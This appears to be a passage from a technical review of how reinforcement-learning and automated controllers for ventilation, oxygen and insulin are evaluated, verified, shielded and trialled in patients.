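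*Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2025) describes a method that predicts a ventilated patient's next state by averaging what happened to similar patients on similar settings, giving more weight to closer matches. To reduce confounding, it also matches patients on a risk score calculated at the start of ventilation. Repeating the prediction simulates a whole course of ventilation, so a clinician can look at the oxygen levels and settings as well as the total reward. The basic reward was for raising SpO2 when it was below 95%, and some policies also had penalties for large breaths and high FiO2. The table shows the predicted results for four policies.

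| Policy | Courses ending at SpO2 of 95% or more | Steps with FiO2 of 60% or more | Steps with breaths of 10 ml/kg or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 98.1% | 25.6% | 24.2% |
| Decision tree, no penalties | 100% | 99.3% | 0.9% |
| Decision tree, with penalties | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network, with penalties | 99.9% | 11.8% | 0.8% |

The tree without penalties has a perfect record on SpO2 because it gave nearly everyone high oxygen nearly all the time. Only 13% of patients had started at or below 95%, so most did not need high oxygen. Anyone who looked only at final SpO2 would have picked this policy.

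Changing the evaluation method also changed which policy looked best. The neural networks scored higher under fitted Q-evaluation, the network without penalties scored particularly poorly under weighted importance sampling, and policies with penalties scored higher under the matching method. A developer who reports only one method may have chosen the one that makes their policy look best.

The matching method also has a weakness. When no past record is close enough to count, its formula, as printed, returns zero for the next state. If the software rescales each reading so that the average is zero, as is commonly done, a patient whom the policy brought to a state unlike any in the records would next appear as an average patient. Chang and Kuo's simulator ends the run instead, which is safer.

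**Results by patient group.** The tree with penalties never used high oxygen or large breaths. Among patients whose SpO2 finished below 95%, it fell by an average of 1.9 points under this policy and rose by 0.6 under the neural network. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tree does less for critical patients who need aggressive settings. That is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. They kept a fifth of 10,739 episodes for testing, and the averages probably come from about six patients for the tree and three for the neural network.

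Small groups are a general problem because splitting the records also splits the effective sample size. If the effective sample size is 64 patients and a group makes up a tenth of the sample, the group's effective sample size is only about six. The analyst should report this number beside each group's result and treat a small number as a gap in the evidence. For an oxygen policy, the groups should include patients whose pulse oximeters may read too high, and the outcome should be oxygen saturation measured in blood samples.

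*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* reports that reviews of reinforcement learning for clinical decisions emphasise that changing the reward can fundamentally change what the algorithm recommends. A policy that does well under only one of several plausible rewards is a poor candidate when people disagree about the weights.

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) used a method it calls cross off-policy evaluation to test policies for choosing the ventilator settings PEEP and FiO2 for Dutch patients with COVID-19. The reward combined measures of gas exchange during treatment with mortality and duration at the end. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in the first round. The researchers then rescored those policies with different weights on the interim and final parts of the reward, and 44% of those were suboptimal.

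More than 9,000 policies remain, from a study of 1,118 admissions. With more than 120 candidate policies per admission, some will have passed by luck. Cross-evaluation is also better at finding wrong weights in the reward than harms the reward leaves out. Every version of the reward used the same components, which did not include breathlessness, so none could penalise a policy for causing it.

The Dutch study also introduced delta-Q, which compares the estimated value of the policy's action with that of the doctor's. Sorting decisions by delta-Q gives clinicians a short list of cases where the policy's action has the largest estimated advantage. But delta-Q depends on the same reward as the policy, so reviewers should also see cases where the policy's settings are far from the doctor's but the estimated values are close. In those cases, the reward may leave out something the doctor was treating.

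Inspecting a policy's recommendations has already revealed errors that its scores did not. Gottesman and colleagues discovered the under-treatment of very sick sepsis patients this way. They also found that an agent that could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator did so far more often than clinicians. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could give. The excess disappeared when the researchers let it give fluids and vasopressors as well.

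A policy is easier to review when people can read its rules. One of Lee and colleagues' decision trees based its main decisions on whether carbon dioxide in the blood was below 19.5 mmHg or at least 92.1 mmHg. Clinicians normally aim for very different ranges, so a reviewer could question the rule without examining any patients.

*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for a prospective observational study that will measure how much of the time clinicians' settings fall within the system's recommended ranges. The study will also record the size and direction of each difference, and how long clinicians take to make a change the system has proposed. High agreement would show that the advice resembles what clinicians already do, but not that the advice is good. The disagreements will be more informative if someone asks the clinicians for their reasons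 while they still remember them.

### Releasing a policy only if it passes

The methods described so far produce an estimate, and a person decides what to do with it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build the decision into the algorithm. The user defines a harm, and the algorithm may replace the existing policy only if a statistical test shows, at a chosen confidence level, that the harm will not increase.

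Let *D* be the recorded data and *a*(*D*) the policy that the algorithm returns. The function *g* measures how much more harm a policy causes than the existing one, so a value of zero or less is acceptable. The requirement is:

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return a policy that increases the harm in at most 5% of the datasets it might receive. It searches for a promising policy, estimates the harm using importance weighting or a similar method, and adds a margin for uncertainty. If the estimate plus the margin is no worse than the harm under existing care, it returns the new policy. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

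The margin can be large. Suppose a patient has low glucose on 20% of days, and the records hold the equivalent of 180 independent days under the new policy. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, gives a margin at 95% confidence of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 180}} \approx 0.09$$

The new policy would pass only if its estimated rate was below about 11%. Student's t-test, the other main tool, usually needs less data but relies on an approximation.

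The method was tested on insulin doses before meals, using a detailed simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased hypoglycaemia, even though its reward penalised hypoglycaemia. The method never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data. Its true failure rate could still be about 1.5%, given the number of trials.

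Even with a penalty for hypoglycaemia, the standard algorithm could accept more of it in exchange for better glucose at other times, or could propose a harmful policy because its estimates were poor. The safety test blocks both. It is most useful when the reward omits the harm. For example, an oxygen controller trained to maximise time within an SpO2 range could also be required to pass a test on how often blood samples show a saturation below 88%.

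The guarantee is weaker for hospital records than for the simulation. In the insulin example, the researchers knew which policy had produced the data. With hospital records, they have to estimate the clinicians' policies, which depend on reasons that nobody recorded, so a test at "95% confidence" can be wrong far more than 5% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the average across patients, as a budget in constrained learning does. Thomas and colleagues say that the method does not prevent harms the user never considered.

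Repeated updates also add to the risk. If a manufacturer retrains a controller every month and each update has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful update in 20 months is about 64%. The manufacturer can keep the total risk acceptable by setting a smaller δ for each update, but each test will then need more data.

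## Testing in simulation and proving properties

Past records hold little evidence about settings that clinicians rarely used. Simulators can supply some, because a developer can run a policy on a simulated patient with any settings for any length of time. A mathematical proof covers every case the patient model allows. Both methods depend on how well the model represents a real patient and on whether the requirement being checked is the right one.

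### How a simulated patient works

A simulated patient is a set of equations that calculates the body's next state from its present state and the treatment. The simplest model of a ventilated lung treats it as a balloon on a tube:

$$P = R \times \text{flow} + \frac{V}{C} + \text{PEEP}$$

*P* is the pressure at the airway opening, *R* the resistance of the airways, *V* the volume of gas the breath has added, and *C* the compliance, which is how much the lungs expand for each unit of pressure. With a compliance of 30 ml/cmH2O and a PEEP of 10 cmH2O, a breath of 420 ml produces a pressure of 24 cmH2O once the flow stops.

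More complete models also include the blood. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator with separate equations for the airways, the air sacs, the capillaries around them, the arteries, the veins and the tissues. Gas that leaves one compartment has to enter another, and the computer repeatedly solves the equations in turn to follow the patient over time.

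To validate a simulator, its developers compare its predictions with measurements they did not use to build it. Kitware's *Building Medical Digital Twins with Pulse* describes a comparison of a virtual ventilator and patient with a real ventilator attached to a mechanical lung. This is a good check of pressures and flows, but it can't confirm how a patient's blood oxygen would respond, because a mechanical lung has no blood.

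For insulin, researchers often use the Dalla-Man model, which follows glucose and insulin through ten compartments of the body. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) reports that the model's meal equations come from measurements on about 41 people, and that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the model in place of animal trials. The version in the paper leaves out exercise, which is a common cause of low glucose, and glucagon, a hormone that helps the body recover from it. A controller could therefore look safer or more dangerous in the model than it would be in a person.

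The comparison also has to cover the settings the new policy will choose. Real lungs stiffen as they fill, but in the balloon model every extra 100 ml adds the same 3.3 cmH2O of pressure. A policy trained in that model would learn to treat large breaths as gentler than they are, and testing it in the same model would not reveal the mistake.

### Trained on one patient, tested on others

A developer should at least test a policy on simulated patients that were not used to train it. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how much difference this can make. It compared eight algorithms for constrained learning, which sets a budget for harm. The researchers trained each one on one simulated patient per age group and diabetes type, then tested it on others with different insulin sensitivity and absorption.

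The targets were to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time, and to keep a risk score for high and low readings below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none met either target on the unseen patients. For those seven, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. With constrained policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, it fell from 87.3% to 76.7%.

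Training on a single patient is a severe test, which the researchers chose because data on individual patients are scarce. A policy trained on hundreds of patients would probably lose less on new ones. But the simulated patients differ only in the numbers used in a shared set of equations, and real patients can differ in ways those equations leave out. The study shows that a safety budget met in training may not hold for the next patient, but the drop in a hospital could be smaller or larger than in simulation.

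### A ventilator policy on 98 digital twins

Yu and colleagues trained a ventilator policy on hospital records, then tested it on simulated patients whose equations they had not used in training.

Every two hours, the policy sets PEEP, FiO2, the breathing rate, the inspiratory pressure, and the ratio of inhalation to exhalation time. These settings can be combined in 13,440 ways. The records covered 11,585 patients, and the team kept a fifth of the data for testing. The algorithm is a form of conservative Q-learning that penalises unfamiliar actions more heavily when its estimates are uncertain.

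The reward is +1 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −1 if not. At each earlier step, it is:

$$r_t = 0.5\,\frac{A_t - A_{t+1}}{A_{\max}} + 0.5\,\frac{D_t - D_{t+1}}{D_{\max}}$$

*A* is the APACHE-II severity score and *D* is the driving pressure, which is the peak pressure minus PEEP and indicates strain on the lungs. This formula correctly rewards a fall in severity, whereas the one printed for DeepVent rewards a rise.

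Working through the formula still reveals two weaknesses. Without a discount, the intermediate driving pressures cancel out, so only the first and last values count. This term gives the same total whether a patient's driving pressure drops from 25 to 15 cmH2O on the first day or at the end of the fifth. A discount favours the earlier drop, but the reward never counts the hours spent at high pressure. The policy also sets the pressure, so it can increase this part of the reward by turning the pressure down, even if the patient then gets too little gas.

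The simulator could check for that second problem. Yu and colleagues created 98 "digital twins" of patients with acute respiratory failure. They drew each twin's lung stiffness, airway resistance and starting blood gases from ranges calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital, so each twin represents a plausible patient rather than a particular one. A twin passed if its arterial blood had an oxygen pressure of at least 60 mmHg and a carbon dioxide pressure of at most 60 mmHg, and its peak airway pressure was at most 35 cmH2O.

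The table compares the results with scores from fitted Q-evaluation, the record-based method described in the previous section. The paper gives the twin results as percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number of twins.

| Policy | Score estimated from records | Twins within all three limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% (43 of 98) |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% (41 of 98) |
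| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% (34 of 98) |
| Yu and colleagues' policy | 0.87 | 48.0% (47 of 98) |

All three learned policies beat the clinicians on the record-based score. On the twins, two of them did worse than the clinicians, and DeepVent did worst despite its second-highest estimated score. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence against relying on record-based evaluation, but the two columns measure different things. The first estimates the reward, which is mostly about survival and severity, and the second counts safe blood gases and pressures. The mismatch could come from poor estimates, a reward that neglects gas exchange, or both.

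The paper's own policy came first in both columns, but on the twins it beat the clinicians by four patients, and more than half the twins still broke at least one limit. The clinicians' result comes from a policy derived from American records, so no doctor treated the twins or responded when one got worse.

The three limits could miss serious harm. Plateau and peak pressures are close in the type of ventilation that Yu and colleagues studied, so a limit of 35 would allow much of the large-breath treatment that led to more deaths in the ARDS Network trial. The limits also don't cover tidal volume, sedation, breathlessness, or injury that builds up over days. The team separately reported that driving pressure fell in 44 of the twins, but the policy was rewarded for lowering it, so this is weak evidence that the policy serves patients.

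### Searching for the run that fails

A set of 98 patients may not include one who exposes a fault. In falsification, a computer searches for such a patient. The developer states a requirement precisely, and the computer calculates how narrowly each simulated run meets it and keeps changing the conditions to shrink the margin.

The requirement has to be in a language a computer can check. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "within 60 seconds" to ordinary logic. Take the requirement that if SpO2 is below 88%, oxygen rises within 60 seconds. "Rises" is too vague, so suppose it means that FiO2 goes up by at least 2 percentage points. If *S*(*t*) is SpO2 and *F*(*t*) is FiO2 at time *t*, the margin for a whole run is:

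$$\rho = \min_{t}\; \max\Big(S(t) - 88,\;\; \max_{t \le t' \le t+60}\big[F(t') - F(t)\big] - 2\Big)$$

At any moment, the controller meets the requirement if SpO2 is high enough or if oxygen rises enough, so the formula takes the larger of the two margins. The controller must meet the requirement at every moment, so the result for the whole run is the margin at its worst moment. A negative result means the controller broke the requirement.

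| Time (s) | SpO2 (%) | FiO2 (%) | Largest rise in next 60 s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 90 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 87 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| 60 | 86 | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| 80 | 90 | 42 | run ends first | at least 2 |
| 100 | 92 | 43 | run ends first | at least 4 |
| 120 | 93 | 45 | run ends first | at least 5 |

This run passes with a margin of 1, set at 40 seconds. The margin shows the search where to look, which a pass result alone would not. If the search delays the controller's response by 20 seconds and SpO2 stays the same, FiO2 reaches only 42% by 100 seconds and the margin falls to 0. With a delay of 40 seconds, FiO2 is still 40% at 100 seconds and the margin is −1, so the search has found a failure. An engineer can now ask whether such a delay could happen, for example because a cold foot slows the blood to the probe.

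Margins in different units need rescaling before the formula compares them, or the search will concentrate on whichever quantity has the larger numbers. The language also limits which harms a requirement can describe. "Never below 80%" does not distinguish a two-second dip from an hour-long one, although the total time below the limit matters to the patient. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds requirements on total time and applies them to an artificial pancreas, a pump that adjusts insulin automatically, over windows of three and six hours.

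Chen and colleagues describe two earlier searches for failures in insulin controllers. The first found violations of three of about six requirements for a PID controller. It found no violations of the other three, which prohibited prolonged high or low glucose. This is encouraging, but the search may have missed some violations.

The second search tested the complete, unmodified software of a controller that stops the pump when it predicts low glucose. People had already used this controller at home in a clinical trial. The search found patterns of sensor noise that made the controller's forecasts wrong and kept it from stopping or restarting the pump correctly. The researchers concluded that they needed to repeat the search with more realistic noise, since a simulator can generate patterns that no real sensor would produce.

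A falsification search tests whether the controller meets the requirement, but does not check whether the requirement itself is right. A controller that met the requirement above would still add oxygen whenever a loose probe gave a falsely low reading.

### Checking every state of a ventilator

In model checking, a program examines every state the software can reach, instead of searching only some of them. The engineer first describes the software as a set of states and the events that move it between them. A ventilator controller with seven modes and two valves, each open or closed, has 28 combinations. The program can confirm that no sequence of events leads to fail-safe mode with the inlet valve open. Real models have far more states, so engineers sometimes use a theorem prover instead, to show that if a rule holds before an event, it still holds afterward.

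Ventilator makers don't always use these methods. In 2020, an international team of physicists, engineers and doctors designed the Mechanical Ventilator Milano for the pandemic. According to *Developing a Prototype of a Mechanical Ventilator Controller from Requirements to Code* (2021), the team didn't use formal methods because it lacked the time and skills. The paper describes a later prototype of part of the controller. The prototype's developers began with a simple model, added detail in stages, proved that each stage was consistent with the one before, and generated the C++ code automatically.

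The same ventilator became a shared test problem for ABZ 2024, a conference on formal methods. *The Mechanical Lung Ventilator Case Study* (Bonfanti and Gargantini, 2024) sets out about 370 requirements for a simplified version that leaves out audible alarms and the component that supervised the others. Five teams published solutions. One of them, van Dortmont, Keiren and Willemse (2024), wrote the requirements as formulas and used a model checker to test a model of the ventilator against them. Their work revealed a few incomplete or unclear requirements, which Bonfanti and Gargantini corrected in the document.

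Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2024), in *FRETting and Formal Modelling*, give specific examples. They tried to rewrite 142 of the requirements in a structured form of English that software can turn into temporal logic, and found several defects:

- One requirement let staff start a recruitment manoeuvre, a long inflation that reopens collapsed air sacs, by pressing a button. Another had it start only at the end of an inward breath.
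- After a failed self-test, the controller was not to proceed to ventilation. The requirement had no end point, so a programmer who followed it literally could leave the ventilator locked.
- The mode between the self-test and ventilation had two names, and two diagrams disagreed about whether the ventilator could go from that mode back to the self-test.
- One requirement was an unfinished sentence.

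The case study document was never the specification of a real ventilator, so the Milano machine may not have had these defects. The team found them by having to state the requirements exactly during translation and modelling, before a theorem prover had checked anything.

Some of the defects also need a clinician to resolve. Farrell and colleagues had no ventilator expert to ask, for example, whether the manoeuvre should begin at once or wait for the end of the breath. They settled the self-test problem themselves by adding that the ban lasts until someone switches the machine off.

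They then built a model of part of the controller, and the software proved all 79 statements needed to show that the model was consistent. They still had more than 60 requirements to model, and others could not be formalised at all. The first requirement in the document is that the ventilator supports patients who need ventilation and weigh more than 40 kg. The machine cannot check either condition, so the proof did not cover whether a particular patient should be on the ventilator.

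### Proving that glucose stays in range

A device's modes and valve positions can be listed one by one, but glucose varies continuously. Reachable-set analysis therefore calculates a region that contains every course glucose could take. The program starts with the full range of initial conditions, works out where they could lead in the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation from that larger region. If the region contains no dangerous values, none of the possible courses reaches one.

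Chen and colleagues applied this to a simple controller that switches between five insulin rates as glucose rises and falls. The patient eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, starts with a glucose of 120 to 160 mg/dL, and sleeps for 12 hours. The sensor may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction at every reading. The team checked three requirements for two sets of insulin rates:

| Requirement | Lower rates | Higher rates |
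|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 mg/dL | Proved | Proved |
| Never above 300 mg/dL | Not proved | Proved |
| Between 70 and 180 mg/dL in the last two hours | Not met | Not met |

The lower rates may still keep glucose below 300, since no simulation went above it. The calculated region is always somewhat larger than the true one, so it can touch 300 even when the true region does not. If the calculated region stays below 300, that proves the true one does too.

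For the higher rates, the proof covers every meal size, starting glucose and sensor error within the stated ranges, which no number of simulations could do. But it covers only one set of patient parameters, and the diabetes testbed showed that safety can carry over poorly from one patient to another. The proof also assumes no exercise and no second meal. Chen and colleagues present the controller as a test problem, not a design for patients.

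The same idea works for neural networks. Suppose one unit of a network calculates an insulin dose from glucose *g* and the insulin still active in the body *i*:

$$\text{dose} = \max(0,\; 0.02\,g - 0.1\,i - 2)$$

If *g* is between 70 and 100 mg/dL and *i* is between 0 and 3 units, the bracket is largest when *g* is 100 and *i* is 0. The dose is zero there, so one calculation shows that it is zero for all of the infinitely many combinations in these ranges. Verifying a full network this way means passing ranges through thousands of neurons. The ranges tend to grow looser at each layer, so large networks are harder to verify.

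Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verified a neural network that doses an antibiotic. They proved that the drug level never exceeds the safe limit, however long treatment lasts. A simplified version of the argument shows how a proof can cover unlimited time. Suppose the limit is 20 mg/L, and someone proves that for any starting level from 0 to 20, the network's next dose can't raise the level above 20. Between doses the level only falls, so it is still between 0 and 20 when the next dose is due, and the same proof applies again.

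A network that never gave any antibiotic would also stay below the upper limit on the drug level. That limit protects the patient from the drug, but a developer needs a second requirement, such as a minimum level by the second day, to make sure the network treats the infection. Similarly, a ventilator that never delivered a breath would satisfy any upper limit on pressure. Every safety proof that shows only that a quantity stays below a limit has this gap.

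### Shields that check each action

If a network is too large to prove safe, a developer can put a smaller program, called a run-time shield, between it and the equipment. The shield checks each action and changes or blocks the dangerous ones, so the proof only has to cover the shield.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin system that uses a shield to limit a learned model's doses. Every five minutes, the learned model and a simple PID controller each calculate an insulin dose. The shield compares their totals over the past three hours. If the model's total exceeds the PID controller's by more than the insulin the person needs for three hours without eating, the shield cuts the model's dose. The reasoning is that all correct controllers give about the same amount of insulin in the long run and differ mainly in timing.

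The team tested the shield on 21 simulated patients, with a good learned model and with a sabotaged one that gave ten times the dose.

| Controller | Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 82.5% |
| Learned model, no shield | 88.4% |
| Learned model with shield | 86.8% |
| Sabotaged model, no shield | 0% |
| Sabotaged model with shield | 78.2% |

Without the shield, the sabotaged model kept every patient's glucose below 70 mg/dL constantly, which would have killed them. With the shield, their glucose was in range for more than the 70% of the time that the American Diabetes Association recommends. But time in range doesn't distinguish high readings from low ones, and the low ones matter most in an overdose. In adolescents, the shield also reduced the good model's time in range from 85.2% to 82.4%, barely better than the simple controller's 82.0%.

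The part of the software that limits the dose is 25 lines long. The comparable function in OpenAPS has 1,192 lines, which makes it much harder to reason about. Venugopalan and colleagues proved key parts of their code correct and found nine bugs while doing so. The dosing algorithms were sound. The bugs were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings, but that subtly affected dosing, so verifying only the dosing formula would have missed them.

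Their proof also treats the patient's true glucose as separate from the sensor reading and allows for the manufacturer's stated sensor error. Such a requirement should be written in terms of true glucose because that is what harms the patient. As Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge, the proof assumes that the sensor error stays within the stated bounds. The team also had to translate the proved code into another programming language by hand, so they relied on ordinary tests to catch translation errors.

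To handle changes in the patient's body, the system compares the actual fall in glucose with the expected fall. If glucose drops at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, it stops the insulin, and if the difference lasts more than two hours, it alerts the patient and hands over control. In one failure unrelated to dosing, a user who went canoeing out of reach of the internet could not get warnings of low glucose, because a separate app sent them through an online service. The developers moved the warnings into the core program.

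The researchers tried a predictive shield on the diabetes testbed. A neural network forecasts glucose for each dose the policy is considering, and the shield penalises any dose forecast to take glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the real limit of 70. The researchers prove that if there is a 95% probability that the forecast is no more than 10 mg/dL too high, a dose the shield permits has at least a 95% probability of keeping glucose at 70 or above over the forecast period.

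That leaves a possible 5% failure rate for each forecast. With twelve independent two-hour forecasts a day, glucose could fall too low on up to 46% of days. The policy can also still choose a penalised dose, because the shield only makes it less likely. The shield suspends its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80.

In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the eight algorithms and barely changed it for the other two. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, the gains ranged from 2 to 14 points. Without a pump, time in range rose for all eight, but glucose became more variable under three of them. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse because it repeatedly corrected high glucose too strongly and then recommended food for the resulting low.

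The forecasts may be less accurate in practice. Their average error over two hours was about 2.8 mg/dL, well below the 10 mg/dL of sensor error that Chen and colleagues allowed for, but the network had learned from data from the same simulator it was forecasting. The researchers warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and a patient would also need the shield at those times.

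### A proof that works for either range

A proof that a controller meets its target does not show that the target is right for the patient. For example, engineers might prove that an oxygen controller for preterm babies returns SpO2 to 85–89% within two minutes of any disturbance in a stated set, and then keeps it there. The same proof might also succeed for a range of 91–95%, but in the pooled trials, more babies died in the group with the lower range. *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Active Medical Devices* (2017) leaves the choice of requirements to validation, which has to show that they reflect what the stakeholders want.

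### Stress tests for the objective

A developer can use the same simulators to look for faults in the objective. For example, a ventilator's objective might be the percentage of hours with SpO2 in range, minus a weight *w* times the percentage of hours with plateau pressure above 30 cmH2O. The table gives invented results for three policies.

| Policy | SpO2 in range | Pressure above 30 | Score, *w* = 0.1 | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 1 |
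|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 85% | 2% | 84.8 | 84 | 83 |
| Moderate | 92% | 10% | 91 | 87 | 82 |
| Forceful | 97% | 40% | 93 | 77 | 57 |

To test the objective under strong optimisation, the developer removes any penalty that keeps the policy close to existing care, uses a more capable algorithm than the product will have, trains it for longer, and inspects the resulting policy. At a weight of 0.1, this would find the forceful policy, which exceeds the pressure limit 40% of the time. A less capable algorithm might have stopped at the moderate policy and made the objective look safe. The insulin experiments, in which optimising cost ruined glucose control, are a full-scale example of this test.

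A bad result in simulation can come from the training, the objective or the simulator, so the developer should calculate the score the policy achieved. If the score is low, the training failed. If the score is high but the simulated patient did badly, the objective is at fault. If the score is high because the simulated patient did something no real body could do, the simulator needs repair.

Varying the weights shows whether the choice of policy depends on them. The moderate policy scores highest for any weight between about 0.17 and 0.88, so if clinicians and former patients would all choose a weight in that range, they don't need to agree on the exact figure. If some would choose 0.1 and others 1, the choice of policy depends on a disagreement about values, which they have to settle before training.

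**Adding a harm the objective omits.** Suppose the moderate policy needs heavy sedation for 60% of hours and the gentle one for 20%. At a weight of 0.5, the moderate policy leads by 3 points. Subtracting 0.075 points for each percentage point of hours under heavy sedation would remove that lead, so almost any concern about sedation changes the choice, and the objective should include it. If the simulator doesn't model the harm, the team can estimate it from records or ask clinicians what each policy's settings would require. A falsification search can also look for runs that score high but cause a lot of the omitted harm.

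**Clinicians should judge the extreme cases.** Average cases reveal little, because most objectives agree with good care when the patient is doing well. Reviewers should see the runs that score highest, the runs whose ranking reverses after a small change in weights, and the runs that only just meet a formal requirement. They should compare pairs of complete courses of treatment without knowing the scores or which policy produced each course, and explain each choice. If they consistently prefer the lower-scoring course, their reasons should show what the objective leaves out.

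However, the clinicians who review a policy can hold the same mistaken belief that is built into its objective. Before the ARDS Network trial, reviewers would probably have approved a policy that chose a tidal volume of 12 ml/kg, especially after seeing how well it maintained the patient's oxygen level.

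## Trials in patients and handing over control in stages

It took a randomised trial to show that breaths of 12 ml/kg were killing patients, and an automatic controller needs the same kind of test. In two large trials of closed-loop control published in March 2026, patients under automatic control did about as well as patients whom staff managed by hand.

### ACTiVE: better settings, same recovery

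The ACTiVE trial compared INTELLiVENT-ASV, the closed-loop ventilation mode, with conventional ventilation that followed a strict protocol. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports that seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation, if doctors expected them to need it for at least a day. The investigators randomised 1,514 patients and analysed 1,201. According to The Bottom Line, the numbers differ because staff asked for written consent after treatment had begun and did not get it for about a fifth of each group.

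| Outcome | Closed loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days at day 28 (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths by day 28 | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Ventilation in the "critical" zone (13% of patients) | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| Severe hypoxaemia (very low blood oxygen) | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

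Chance could easily explain the differences in the first two rows. Survivors spent 0.7 days longer on the ventilator under closed-loop control, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 1.4 days, so a slightly longer time on the ventilator is more likely than a slightly shorter one. The differences in the last two rows favour closed-loop control, but they were no longer statistically significant once the investigators allowed for the number of outcomes tested.

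The clearest gain was in ventilation quality, which the investigators graded using predefined zones. They had enough data to do this for only about 156 patients, who may not have been typical, and The Bottom Line calls the criteria subjective.

### FiO2-C: steadier oxygen for preterm babies

The FiO2-C trial, reported in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 1,082 babies born at 23 to 27 weeks in 32 units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Half had a ventilator that adjusted the oxygen concentration (FiO2) automatically, and nurses could also adjust it. For the other half, nurses made all the adjustments.

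The main outcome was death, severe bowel disease, chronic lung disease or severe eye disease. At least one of these occurred in 39% of babies under automatic control and 41% of those under manual control. The odds ratio was 0.90, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.24. Nine per cent of each group died. Bowel disease affected 5% and 7% respectively, lung disease 21% and 23%, and severe eye disease 18% and 19%.

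The trial stopped before reaching its planned 2,340 babies. Too few of the interested units had ventilators with the automatic function (König, Stauch and colleagues, 2024, *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial*). In summer 2023 the trial's independent monitoring committee recommended stopping because the trial could not reach its target with the resources it had.

Franz and colleagues also report four serious incidents related to software function, none with apparent harm to the baby. The trial protocol (Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues, 2019, *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)*) admitted only commercial ventilators whose algorithms had already improved oxygen control in human infants. Short studies of time in range had evidently not exposed every fault. Franz and colleagues conclude that hospitals might consider long-term automatic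 control a safe way to reduce staff work, but that algorithms should be tested before routine use.

### Why steadier readings did not mean healthier patients

Improving a proxy helps patients only as far as the proxy causes the outcome. When Maiwald and colleagues planned the FiO2-C trial, they assumed that automatic control would cut the burden of very low and very high oxygen by 25–50%, and that 25–50% of bad outcomes were associated with such episodes. Multiplying the two gives a relative reduction in bad outcomes of 6–25%. They planned for 12.5%, a fall in the main outcome from 50% to 44%, which required 1,110 babies per group. A 6% reduction would have lowered the outcome only to about 47% and required about 4,000 babies per group.

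Even those figures may be optimistic, because much of the evidence linking low-oxygen episodes to later death or disability is observational. The sickest babies have the most episodes, so part of the link may exist because illness causes the episodes. Maiwald and colleagues also warned that a controller might make swings in SpO2 smaller but more frequent, with unknown effects.

In adults, the best evidence that the proxy is weak comes from the UK-ROX trial of oxygen targets. *Conservative oxygen therapy in mechanically ventilated critically ill adult patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16,500 ventilated patients randomised to an SpO2 target of 90% or to usual care. The lower target cut exposure to extra oxygen by 29%, but 35.4% of those patients died within 90 days, compared with 34.9% under usual care. If a change that large has little or no effect on deaths,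 keeping SpO2 more steadily within an ordinary range probably has little effect either.

Time in range can also be a poor summary of control. In *Automated control of inspired oxygen in mechanically ventilated trauma and acute care* (2026), a trial in 195 adults, patients under automatic control spent less time in the target range than those under manual control (30.1% against 36.8%), but fewer of them had an SpO2 below 88% at any point (22% against 38%). A designer choosing between the two by time in range would have picked manual control, even though automatic control better prevented low oxygen.

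Another plausible explanation, especially for ACTiVE, is that the comparison group already received good care, which left automation less to improve. An earlier meta-analysis of 62 trials with about 5,000 patients, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that automated weaning shortened ventilation in adults by 1.7 days. In a later comment on ACTiVE, NEJM Clinician notes that most of the earlier studies were small or took place in units with variable practice. In ACTiVE, the conventional group received breaths of 6 to 8 ml/kg, and staff checked three times a day whether each patient could breathe with less help.

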